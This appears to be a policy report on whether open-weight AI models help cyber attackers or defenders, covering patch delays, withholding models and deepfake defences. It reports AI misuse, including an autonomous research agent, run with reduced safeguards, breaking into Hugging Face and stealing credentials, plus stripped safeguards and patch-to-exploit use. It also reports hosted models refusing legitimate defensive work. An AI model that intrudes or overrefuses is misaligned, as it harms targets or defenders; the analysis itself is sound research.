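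Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the government had not explained how it would protect the data on unpatched flaws, which would be very useful to an attacker. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The launch announcement promised patching at unprecedented speed and scale but gave no figures for flaws fixed or time saved.

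### From release to installation

Large vendors can release many fixes at once. Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 fixed 570 vulnerabilities, 61 of them critical (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*). The February update fixed only 55, which Bicer describes as well below the recent average (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday February 2026*). These fixes help only customers who install them. An organisation may need to test an update in case it breaks something, and then find a time to restart its machines.

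Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* measures how well customers are fixing flaws. It includes data from more than 13,000 organisations on flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. CyberScoop reports what share of these flaws organisations fixed and how long it took. Security Point Break (2026) gives the wider totals, which count a flaw each time it occurs.

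| Measure | Previous report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix them fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| All flaw instances | 296 million | 527 million |
| Instances fixed | about 49 million | 63.7 million |

Organisations fixed about 30% more instances than a year earlier, but the number of instances grew by 78%, so the share they fixed fell from about 17% to 12%.

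CPO Magazine notes that this decline predates the 2026 advances in AI-driven discovery, since the data run from November 2024 to October 2025. Installation was already falling behind when Mozilla and Microsoft began to release fixes in much larger numbers, and the next report may well be worse.

Organisations can move faster in an emergency. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October 2026 that US agencies had two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a government web server without a password. Attackers had already begun to exploit them, but it was unclear how often they had succeeded.

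### How soon attacks begin

Google's estimate of the average time from a patch to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. Most of the fall came before 2025, so the capable open-weight models of 2026 can't explain it.

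The newsletter Analytics Drift concludes from the latest average figure that faster patching "is not the answer" and that organisations should instead expose fewer systems to attack. Exposing fewer systems is sensible, but the average doesn't show that patching is futile. It would also be minus seven days if attackers exploited one flaw 59 days before its patch and four others six days after theirs, and prompt patching would still protect people from those four.

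Other data suggest that many cases are like those four. The security firm VulnCheck, whose figures Pesoli and colleagues cite, counted 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. The first known attack came after the flaw entered the public catalogue in 71% of cases, and on or before that day in the other 29%. More attackers can also start exploiting a flaw after its patch is released. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the company released patches in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

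Organisations have little time to patch, however. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time before a flaw entered CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 sells security software, so it has an interest in making threats seem urgent. Its figures can't be subtracted directly from Verizon's 43 days, because the two companies may start counting at different points. Even so, a typical organisation seems to leave such a flaw open for weeks after attacks have begun.

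Attackers ignore most flaws, which gives defenders one advantage. Rapid7 found that attackers exploited 0.8% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022, and VulnCheck's figure for 2025 is about 1%. If Microsoft's 570 July flaws were typical, attackers would exploit about six of them. An organisation that could identify those six in advance would hardly need to hurry to fix the rest. This is the best argument for ranking flaws by risk, as CISA and Gold Eagle try to do.

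Published attack code is a poor guide to which flaws matter. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025, far more vulnerabilities than attackers are known to have exploited. It also warned that AI-generated code that purportedly demonstrates attacks is making risk-assessment tools less reliable.

### What attackers have done with AI

Criminals and states have used both hosted and open-weight models. Analytics Drift describes two criminal cases. In one, three teenagers without a coding background used a language model to target the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese telephone company, more than 220,000 times. In the other, a criminal used AI agents against 17 organisations in a month. The second case matches one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, in which the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted programming agent.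 In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same product against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them.

The clearest case of a state group using an open-weight model for an attack dates from July 2025, when Ukraine's government computer emergency team described malicious software that it linked to a Russian state group. The software used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands. The model's weights were public, but the attackers used a copy on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have refused to run it for them.

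These few cases can't show which kind of model attackers prefer. Anthropic can inspect its users' activity and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on a criminal's own machine. Investigators may see an attack without learning that a model was used. The share of attacks that involve open-weight models is therefore unknown, as is the number that would have failed without them.

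Attackers can also break in without finding new flaws. In Verizon's latest data, exploiting vulnerabilities has become the most common way into an organisation, ahead of phishing and stolen passwords. But many of these attacks use flaws that already have patches. Pesoli and colleagues point out that an attacker will buy a stolen password or deceive an employee if that is cheaper than developing a new exploit. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* reports that attackers now use AI during intrusions, but that most breaches still begin with common security gaps.

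### Why slow organisations may lose

Better discovery of software flaws can help large software companies and still leave many of their customers worse off. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these customers "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

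Murphy and Stone start from a theoretical result by Garfinkel and Dafoe. When both sides invest little in finding flaws, more investment by both favours the attacker, because the defender has probably missed whatever the attacker finds. When both already invest heavily, more investment favours the defender, because a program has a limited number of flaws and the defender can eventually fix nearly all of them. The argument assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds.

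A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and the vendor search independently and each find a share *p* of them. If customers install a share *i* of the vendor's fixes in time, the number of flaws attackers can use is

100*p*(1 − *pi*).

The table compares a customer that installs every fix in time with one that installs a quarter of them. In Verizon's data, organisations fully fixed about the same share of exploited flaws.

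| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, all fixes installed | Usable flaws, a quarter installed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 |

As the search improves from 50% to 90%, the first customer becomes safer and the second becomes much less safe. Real attackers and vendors don't search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, the vendor's fixes cover more of the flaws attackers know about, which helps the first customer more than the second.

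Cheaper attacks add to the problem. Murphy and Stone argue that many firms have got away with weak security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2% chance of yielding $100,000, so it is worth $2,000 on average. If it takes $5,000 of expert labour, it isn't worth attempting. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the firm's security hasn't changed. Neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble for such firms, although much of the harm from a breach falls on the people whose data they hold.

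Large organisations give small ones some protection. A shop that uses an online accounting service doesn't have to patch it, and phones can update themselves. The firms most at risk are those with their own servers, custom programs or old products that no vendor maintains, because fixes for other people's software don't help them.

### What open weights change

Finding flaws is still the limiting step in defending code that few people examine, such as a company's internal programs. Open-weight models can help defenders most with such code, because defenders can run them privately. For software such as Firefox and Windows, help with handling existing reports is more useful than another source of reports.

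Pesoli and colleagues suggest using open models to filter reports, draft patches and write tests that show whether a fix works. Hosted models can do these things too, but neither kind can prevent delays when a volunteer has no time to approve a release or a hospital won't restart its machines on a weekday.

Open weights also help attackers study patches. A patch shows which code the vendor changed, so it can lead an attacker to the flaw. Ament and colleagues report that AI can turn public fixes into working exploits. Once an open-weight model can do this, its developer can't refuse such requests, and attackers can use it on every later patch to target customers who haven't installed the update. If these models shorten the time from patch to attack by a week but don't speed up installation, they do net harm to organisations that are slow to update, even if they also helped to find the flaw.

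Defenders can partly avoid the bottleneck by removing whole classes of flaws. When Mozilla's engineers read the records of their AI search, they saw the model repeatedly try one way of escaping the browser's restrictions and fail, because an earlier change to Firefox's design had blocked it. That change protected users against flaws that nobody had yet found. Pesoli and colleagues see similar value in using models to clean up old code, which maintainers can do with their own tests and on their own schedule.

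## When does withholding a model delay defenders more than attackers?

Withholding a model delays defenders more than skilled attackers when those attackers can find a comparable model sooner than defenders can. That alone doesn't justify publishing the weights, because release also equips less skilled abusers who had no other source, and nobody can recall the copies. Researchers have measured very little of what a developer would need to know to weigh these effects for a particular model.

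### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the site processes data. Over a weekend, the agent stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters of machines. The company's log of the agent's actions had more than 17,000 entries.

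The response team wanted to use language models to work out from this log what the attacker had done, which credentials it had touched and which actions were decoys. The team first tried hosted models, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

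*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts that OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own security tests, which it was running with reduced safeguards, and identified an unreleased internal research model as the main cause. Withholding the model did not protect Hugging Face from it.

The incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can block urgent, legitimate work, and that an open-weight model can fill the gap. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how long the team would have waited for an exception from the developers. It also doesn't show that defenders need a model that everyone can download. The developer of a hosted model could relax its safeguards for responders whose identity it has checked, or license a private copy to them, but it would have to arrange this before an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests both options, with emergency access limited to a particular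 case and recorded in logs that nobody can secretly alter.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company was better prepared than most victims would be, since it already had the hardware and staff to run a large model.

### How often models refuse defenders

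*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the language models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate depended heavily on the task.

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a computer) | 43.8% |
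| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Hugging Face's team was also analysing a log when the safeguards stopped it. The students' logs probably contained less attack material.

Models refused 30.5% of requests that used words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But these words explain only a small part of the refusals. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which implies that only about 5% of all requests, and roughly one in eight refused requests, contained them. The researchers found that the meaning of the whole request predicted refusals much better than particular words did.

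Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that included this claim and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claim from the requests that had included it, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers also claim to be authorised, so a model has some reason to distrust the claim. A developer that wants to help real responders therefore needs to verify their identity outside the conversation.

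The study is a poor guide to current refusal rates because its models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, Meta's open-weight model, refused 6.6%. Because the study included only one open-weight model, the difference may come from how each company trained its model rather than from whether the weights are open. The researchers also counted vague answers as refusals and identified refusals with software that looked for typical phrases. But the Hugging Face incident shows that newer hosted models still refuse some legitimate requests.

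### A race to find substitutes

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* presents a mathematical model of how withholding affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. They might steal the weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a comparable foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easily available. The defenders are many separate organisations and programmers, who may lack the money or the legal freedom to look for a substitute.

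Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month stays the same however long it has been looking. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year, its average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the chance that it is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add.

The calculation gives earlier access more weight than later access, using a discount rate *ρ*. A group that finds a substitute after *T* years gets access worth e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ*. Averaged over all possible waits, this comes to

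*λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

Immediate release would give everyone access worth 1/*ρ*. Under restriction, a group gets a fraction *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of that. This fraction rises with *λ*, the rate at which the group finds substitutes. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers more access than defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster.

In Commey's baseline case, attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute for the withheld model, and defenders take 1.43 years. With a discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 73% of the access that immediate release would give them, and defenders get 67%. These are averages, and defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

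Government policy can affect how quickly defenders find a substitute for a withheld model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), China proposed export controls in October that would restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. If adopted, the controls might lengthen the wait for defenders abroad who rely on Chinese tools.

### What release adds for each group

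Faster attackers don't by themselves make release the better choice. If a model adds capability *q* to a group that can use it, immediate release increases that group's expected capability after *t* years by

*q*e^(−*λt*).

This is the model's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group would still have no substitute. The table shows the increase after one year. The first row uses the baseline rates and assumes the model is equally useful to both sides, with *q* = 1. The other two rows are Commey's own counterexamples.

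| Case | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, equal usefulness | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find substitutes faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the last row, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more to attackers' capability than to defenders'. Attackers are less likely to need the released model, but those who do gain much more from it than defenders do.

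Opportunistic attackers add to the case against release. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate won't steal weights or train a model, so release provides nearly the whole capability. If a model were equally useful to all three groups at the baseline rates, release would add about 0.50 units of capability for defenders and 1.39 for the two kinds of attacker together. Leaving aside release's other benefits and harms, a unit of capability would have to do nearly three times as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in attackers' hands for the good to equal the harm.

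One of those drawbacks is that release is irreversible, which Commey models as a one-off loss. A controlled system can also cause such losses, for instance if someone breaks into the provider, though Commey sets them to zero in the baseline case.

The argument for release is stronger if a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, because withholding the model no longer affects what that state can do. Release is then better if the yearly gains from defence and other uses, minus the yearly cost of extra opportunistic misuse, exceed the one-off loss multiplied by the discount rate *ρ*. At the baseline rate of 35%, a one-off loss of $100 million would require a net gain of more than $35 million a year.

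These comparisons also assume that everyone can use the weights as soon as they are public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 but recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run it, which many small defenders can't afford. When Commey allowed for such delays at the baseline values, defenders had to start using the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers for immediate release with safeguards to do better than a period of early access for defenders.

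### When a head start is long enough

Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai have each given selected defenders early access to a model for security work. Commey calculates that this head start succeeds only if the defenders put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the model is publicly released.

Suppose that defenders deploy protection at a rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at a rate *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years. The chance that defenders finish during a very short interval d*t* at time *t* is *μ*e^(−*μt*)d*t*. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−*λt*). Multiplying these and adding up the results over the whole window gives

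∫₀^*τ* *μ*e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*t*) d*t* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The fraction *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The other factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose attackers take about five and a half months on average to find a substitute, the middle of the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI found between open and closed models in security tests. This gives *λ* ≈ 2.2. The table shows the chance of success for windows of different lengths.

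| Length of window | Deployment averages one month (*μ* = 12) | Deployment averages just under five months (*μ* = 2.5) | Deployment averages one year (*μ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 35% | 9% | 4% |
| Three months | 82% | 37% | 17% |
| Six months | 84% | 48% | 25% |
| One year | 85% | 53% | 30% |
| No end | 85% | 53% | 31% |

Extending a window from six months to a year adds at most five percentage points to its chance of success, because attackers will often have found a substitute by then. Faster deployment helps much more. In Commey's more extreme example, attackers need three months on average and defenders need two years. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and making it permanent hardly helps.

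The gap between release dates only roughly approximates the time attackers need, because they might steal a model sooner or lack the hardware to run an open one when it appears. Assuming a constant rate also affects the result, because it allows some attackers to find a substitute almost immediately. If attackers always needed exactly five and a half months, a one-year window would succeed about 68% of the time if deployment took just under five months on average, and 37% if it took a year.

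In this calculation, success means one representative deployment finished in time. The calculation doesn't account for protections that don't work, selected defenders who leak the model, or how many people the protection covers. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, so they may remain exposed after the best-prepared defenders have finished.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and subtracting the harm:

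- controlled access, with no public release;
- a defender-first window of up to two years, followed by open release with safeguards;
- immediate open release with safeguards;
- immediate open release with minimal restrictions.

The baseline values are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data. With these values, a window of 1.72 years scores best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. That window is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and he cautions against treating it as a recommendation.

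Commey therefore also tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of the assumptions, including the speed of each group, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the cost of irreversible release. He then repeated this with wider ranges. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy scored best.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open release with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
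| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Each share is the percentage of the combinations Commey chose to include in which a policy scored best, not the probability that the policy is right. Controlled access did almost as well as release with safeguards under the wider ranges, but it scored best in only 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower than the main ones. An analyst who favours one policy could therefore make it look better by choosing suitable ranges.

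The comparisons within the main ranges are more informative. Controlled access was best in 25% of combinations in the quarter where attackers were slowest relative to defenders, and in 13% in the quarter where they were fastest. Opportunistic misuse had a larger effect, with controlled access best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. The size of openness's other benefits, such as privacy and competition, also mattered more than the attackers' speed. Judging a release only by whether hostile states have substitutes therefore leaves out assumptions that can matter more.

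### Six things nobody has measured

To apply this analysis to a real release, a developer would need to know:

1. how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long different kinds of defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long defenders take to turn access to a model into tested protection that is in use;
4. how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
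5. how much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether it is cheaper to turn a model's abilities into attacks or into defences;
6. how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive material can stay on the defender's own systems.

Existing studies cover parts of this list. Campbell and colleagues measured refusals for three older models but not how long defenders would wait for an exception. AISI's tests show how far open models trail closed ones, which affects how soon attackers can find a substitute, but they don't measure that delay. The third quantity should be among the easiest to collect, because developers that run early-access programmes could ask each participant when it deployed a fix. Commey notes that without such records, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a real head start or never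 protected anyone.

### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Commey considers one form of open release with safeguards, in which a skilled attacker can remove the safeguards but a casual user may leave them in place. These safeguards are worth having if the harm from the misuse they deter is greater than the harm from obstructing defenders plus any other benefits lost. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of defenders' work by 13%.

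Moonshot used a different kind of safeguard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing security-related material from its training. According to Maier, nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. The ability had come from security content in the general training data and security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results alongside those of two other open models.

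| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Someone who downloads the released model gets a much better hacking tool than the previous version, even without retraining it.

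Moonshot justified the release by comparing it with what attackers could already use. AsiaOne quotes the company as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, and Maier reports that Moonshot said K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The comparison with DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, supports this argument. On Moonshot's test, the released version adds little for an attacker who can already run DeepSeek's model, but without the removal it would have been the strongest of the open models listed.

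The comparison with closed models is weaker support, because an attacker whose requests a hosted model refuses may have no equivalent until someone publishes the weights. Moonshot's standard also loosens each time another developer releases a model.

Removing attacks from a model's training data could hurt defenders when they respond to incidents, as well as when they search for flaws. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 to interpret an attacker's commands, and a model trained on fewer attacks may be less able to do that.

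## Which features predict whether defence keeps pace?

Defence has kept pace best where one organisation could protect everyone at once and had a strong reason to do so. It has done worst where victims had to act one by one, or where protection depended on recognising a fake. Scholars had proposed much of the explanation by 2020, before most of the abuse began, but five cases are too few to confirm it.

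### When secrecy helps

Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain how both could be good advice, though in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) he told a mailing list of security researchers that both are often wrong.

According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders. Publishing a program's source code is supposed to help defenders a lot and attackers little. Publishing the location of a minefield does the opposite. A warning that banks circulate about a new fraud may help both sides, and repeating what everyone already knows helps neither.

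Swire also argued that secrecy protects computers less well than it protects armies. A hidden defence works best against the first attack, because attackers learn from each attempt. They can easily probe a firewall or a popular program thousands of times. Attackers can learn about a fake-image detector in the same way, even if its weights are secret.

According to Swire, supporters of open source assume that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. In software, the third has most visibly proved wrong, because many organisations don't install fixes that already exist.

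The first assumption is also doubtful. Arora and colleagues found that vendors patch disclosed flaws faster, but *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attackers move faster too. Compared with limited disclosure by researchers, full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. So even in software, where the evidence for openness is best, disclosure seems to help both sides.

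Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate. Developers who publish weights have the same problem, because attackers rarely report what they gained.

### More effort on both sides

A powerful model lets attackers and defenders do more work for the same money. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who gains when both sides invest more. In one of their examples, a country builds a wall along its border. Half a wall gives little protection because an invader can go round it, so the second half adds far more than the first.

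In their model of software flaws, extra effort by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Murphy and Stone's argument about slow organisations is based on this model.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that four conditions are enough to produce this pattern:

- a defender who fully covers a point can stop any attack there;
- with enough investment, the defender can cover every point;
- with less investment, attackers can find a gap;
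- the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If *A* missiles face *D* interceptors, and each interceptor works with probability *P*, the number of missiles that get through is on average

*A*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

If the defender has one interceptor for each missile and interceptors succeed 50% of the time, five missiles get through when the attacker fires 10, and 50 get through when it fires 100. More investment by both sides always helps the attacker.

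Garfinkel and Dafoe didn't apply their model to fake media, and they left attacks that deceive people, such as phishing, for later work. But a detector seems more like an interceptor than a patch. If it misses a fixed share of fakes, ten times as many fakes means ten times as many misses. Defenders can improve the detector, but they can't run out of fakes to catch the way they can, in principle, run out of flaws to fix in a program.

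Even for software, defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Lambert, who writes about open models, expects the current rise in disclosed vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

The model also suggests an argument that advocates of open release seldom make. Defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may make this more likely. If attackers and defenders ran the same open-weight model, their discoveries might overlap more. Nobody appears to have measured this, and a hosted model available to both sides would have the same effect.

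### The prediction that AI misuse would be hard to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe offered the fullest theory of when publishing AI research would help attackers more than defenders, and they did so before most of the evidence existed.

The paper considers whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it. The second depends on whether they would read and understand the publication, whether it contains everything they need, and whether they could turn knowledge about a defence into a better attack.

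Publication therefore matters most to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. A published scientific insight helps skilled groups, while released weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. An easy-to-use tool also helps people with almost no skill.

Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the common excuse that publishing is fine because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published. They thought researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. Moonshot's defence of Kimi K3.1 Pro, that attackers already had comparable models, is open to the same objection.

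For defenders, they asked the same two questions and added three more:

- How many more people will work on a solution if the research is public?
- Does an effective solution exist?
- How hard is it to spread?

Their examples show how much the last two matter. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and computers can install the patch automatically. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Owners had no simple, complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks in each building. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

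Shevlane and Dafoe predicted that AI misuse would often be like flaws in locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. AI imitates people, so it can exploit social habits such as trusting a familiar voice. These habits are useful and widespread, and they can't be patched like software. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with a potential for misuse would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

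Shevlane and Dafoe's prediction has held up well for sexual deepfakes, which have no equivalent of a patch, but less well for voice fraud. Although people still trust familiar voices, British banks have protected some of them by checking the name on the receiving account. Shevlane and Dafoe allowed for institutional solutions, though they gave more attention to detection. They were also too optimistic about software, where people often don't install patches.

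### Eight features

This theory and the later record suggest eight questions to ask about a problem:

1. Does a fix close the hole for good? A patch can, whereas a detector needs retraining as generators change.
2. Can one organisation apply the defence for everyone? If not, it spreads only as fast as people adopt it.
3. Does the harm depend on deception? If not, exposing a fake doesn't prevent the harm.
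4. Does the defender need the weights, or only samples? The answer affects what open release contributes, but not whether the defence works.
5. Can attackers train against the defence, or test their work on it until it passes?
6. Does the defence sit inside the released model? If so, users can remove it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models from which people have stripped the safeguards.
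7. Would attackers get the capability anyway? If so, withholding the model protects few people.
8. Does someone who can act bear the cost of failure?

In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) propose a different list of six elements: a model's capabilities, who can use it, how easily they can adapt it, how its developer releases it, what safeguards it has, and the social and technical context. Only the last is mainly about the world outside the model. But they also point out that the same model can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Stable Diffusion's capabilities were the same for a forged news photograph and a fake nude, so those capabilities can't explain why a detector helps more against the forged photograph. This is a reason to score problems instead of models.

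The table scores the five cases. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable person might change several of them.

| Feature | Fake images and video | Sexual deepfakes | Voice fraud | Watermarks in open models | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix lasts? | No | No | Payment checks mostly, detectors no | No | Yes, if the patch is sound |
| One organisation can apply it for all? | Partly | Partly | Often, through banks | No | For software that updates itself |
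| Harm depends on deception? | Yes | No | Yes | Often | No |
| What does the defender need? | Mostly samples | Weights for cloaks, neither for removal | Samples for detectors, neither for payment checks | Weights to train in a mark, usually a key to read it | A capable model, open or hosted |
| Attackers can train against it? | Yes | Yes, for cloaks | Detectors yes, payment checks no | Yes | Partly, by studying patches |
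| Defence inside the model? | No | Partly | No | Yes, if trained in | No |
| Attackers would get the capability anyway? | Often | Partly | Usually | Usually | Skilled ones, within months |
| Someone who can act bears the cost? | Rarely | Rarely before 2025 | Often, in Britain | Little before August 2026 | Large vendors, in part |
| Result so far | Useful to fact-checkers, unreliable for automatic removal | Protection came late and is limited | Some impersonation losses fell | Weak against anyone who wants to remove the mark | Good where updates are automatic, poor elsewhere |

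### What separates the better results from the worse

Defence has had better results in parts of voice fraud and software, where a bank or vendor can protect many people at once and loses money or customers if it fails. Attackers also can't defeat a payment check with a better cloning model.

Several features are poor predictors of whether defence keeps pace. A forged news photograph depends on deception and an attack on a server usually doesn't, yet defenders have done better with some software than with forged photographs. Deception mainly determines whether detection could help at all. Whether a defence needs model weights doesn't predict success either. Cloaks needed weights and didn't last, and payment checks needed no model. In all five cases, attackers could get similar capabilities in other ways, though this was much harder for a teenager than for a state agency.

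Comparisons within a case are more informative, because more of the circumstances stay the same. A watermark built into an image decoder is fairly reliable while the decoder stays on a company's server, but users who have the decoder can train the watermark away. The method is the same, so the difference comes from who controls the model. Similarly, a patch protects a self-updating phone within days but may take weeks to reach a company's server.

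Central control helps defence keep pace only when the company that has it also has a reason to use it. xAI and Civitai could both have acted earlier, but each tightened its rules only after outside pressure gave it a reason to.

Some of the evidence about cost is less clear. Britain's reimbursement rule began in October 2024, so it can't explain the earlier part of the fall in losses to people posing as police or bank staff. Losses to CEO fraud also fell sharply in 2025, although its victims got back little of their money. Banks had much less money at stake in those cases, so something else must have helped, unless the fall was chance.

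### Does a software fix last?

In the table, software scores highest on whether fixes last, but new evidence suggests that AI-written fixes often don't. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI agents on five programs with flaws that had no published fix. The agents had to write either an exploit or a repair that stopped the exploit and kept the program working. Software graded each attempt from 0 to 1.

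Repairs scored higher than exploits on two programs and lower on three. On two of those three, the average repair score was zero. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had the highest average repair score of the seven systems, at 0.32, but its exploit score of 0.59 was also close to the highest. Each system had only nine or ten comparisons, and the two tasks were graded differently, so we can't tell from the scores exactly how much the model favours attackers.

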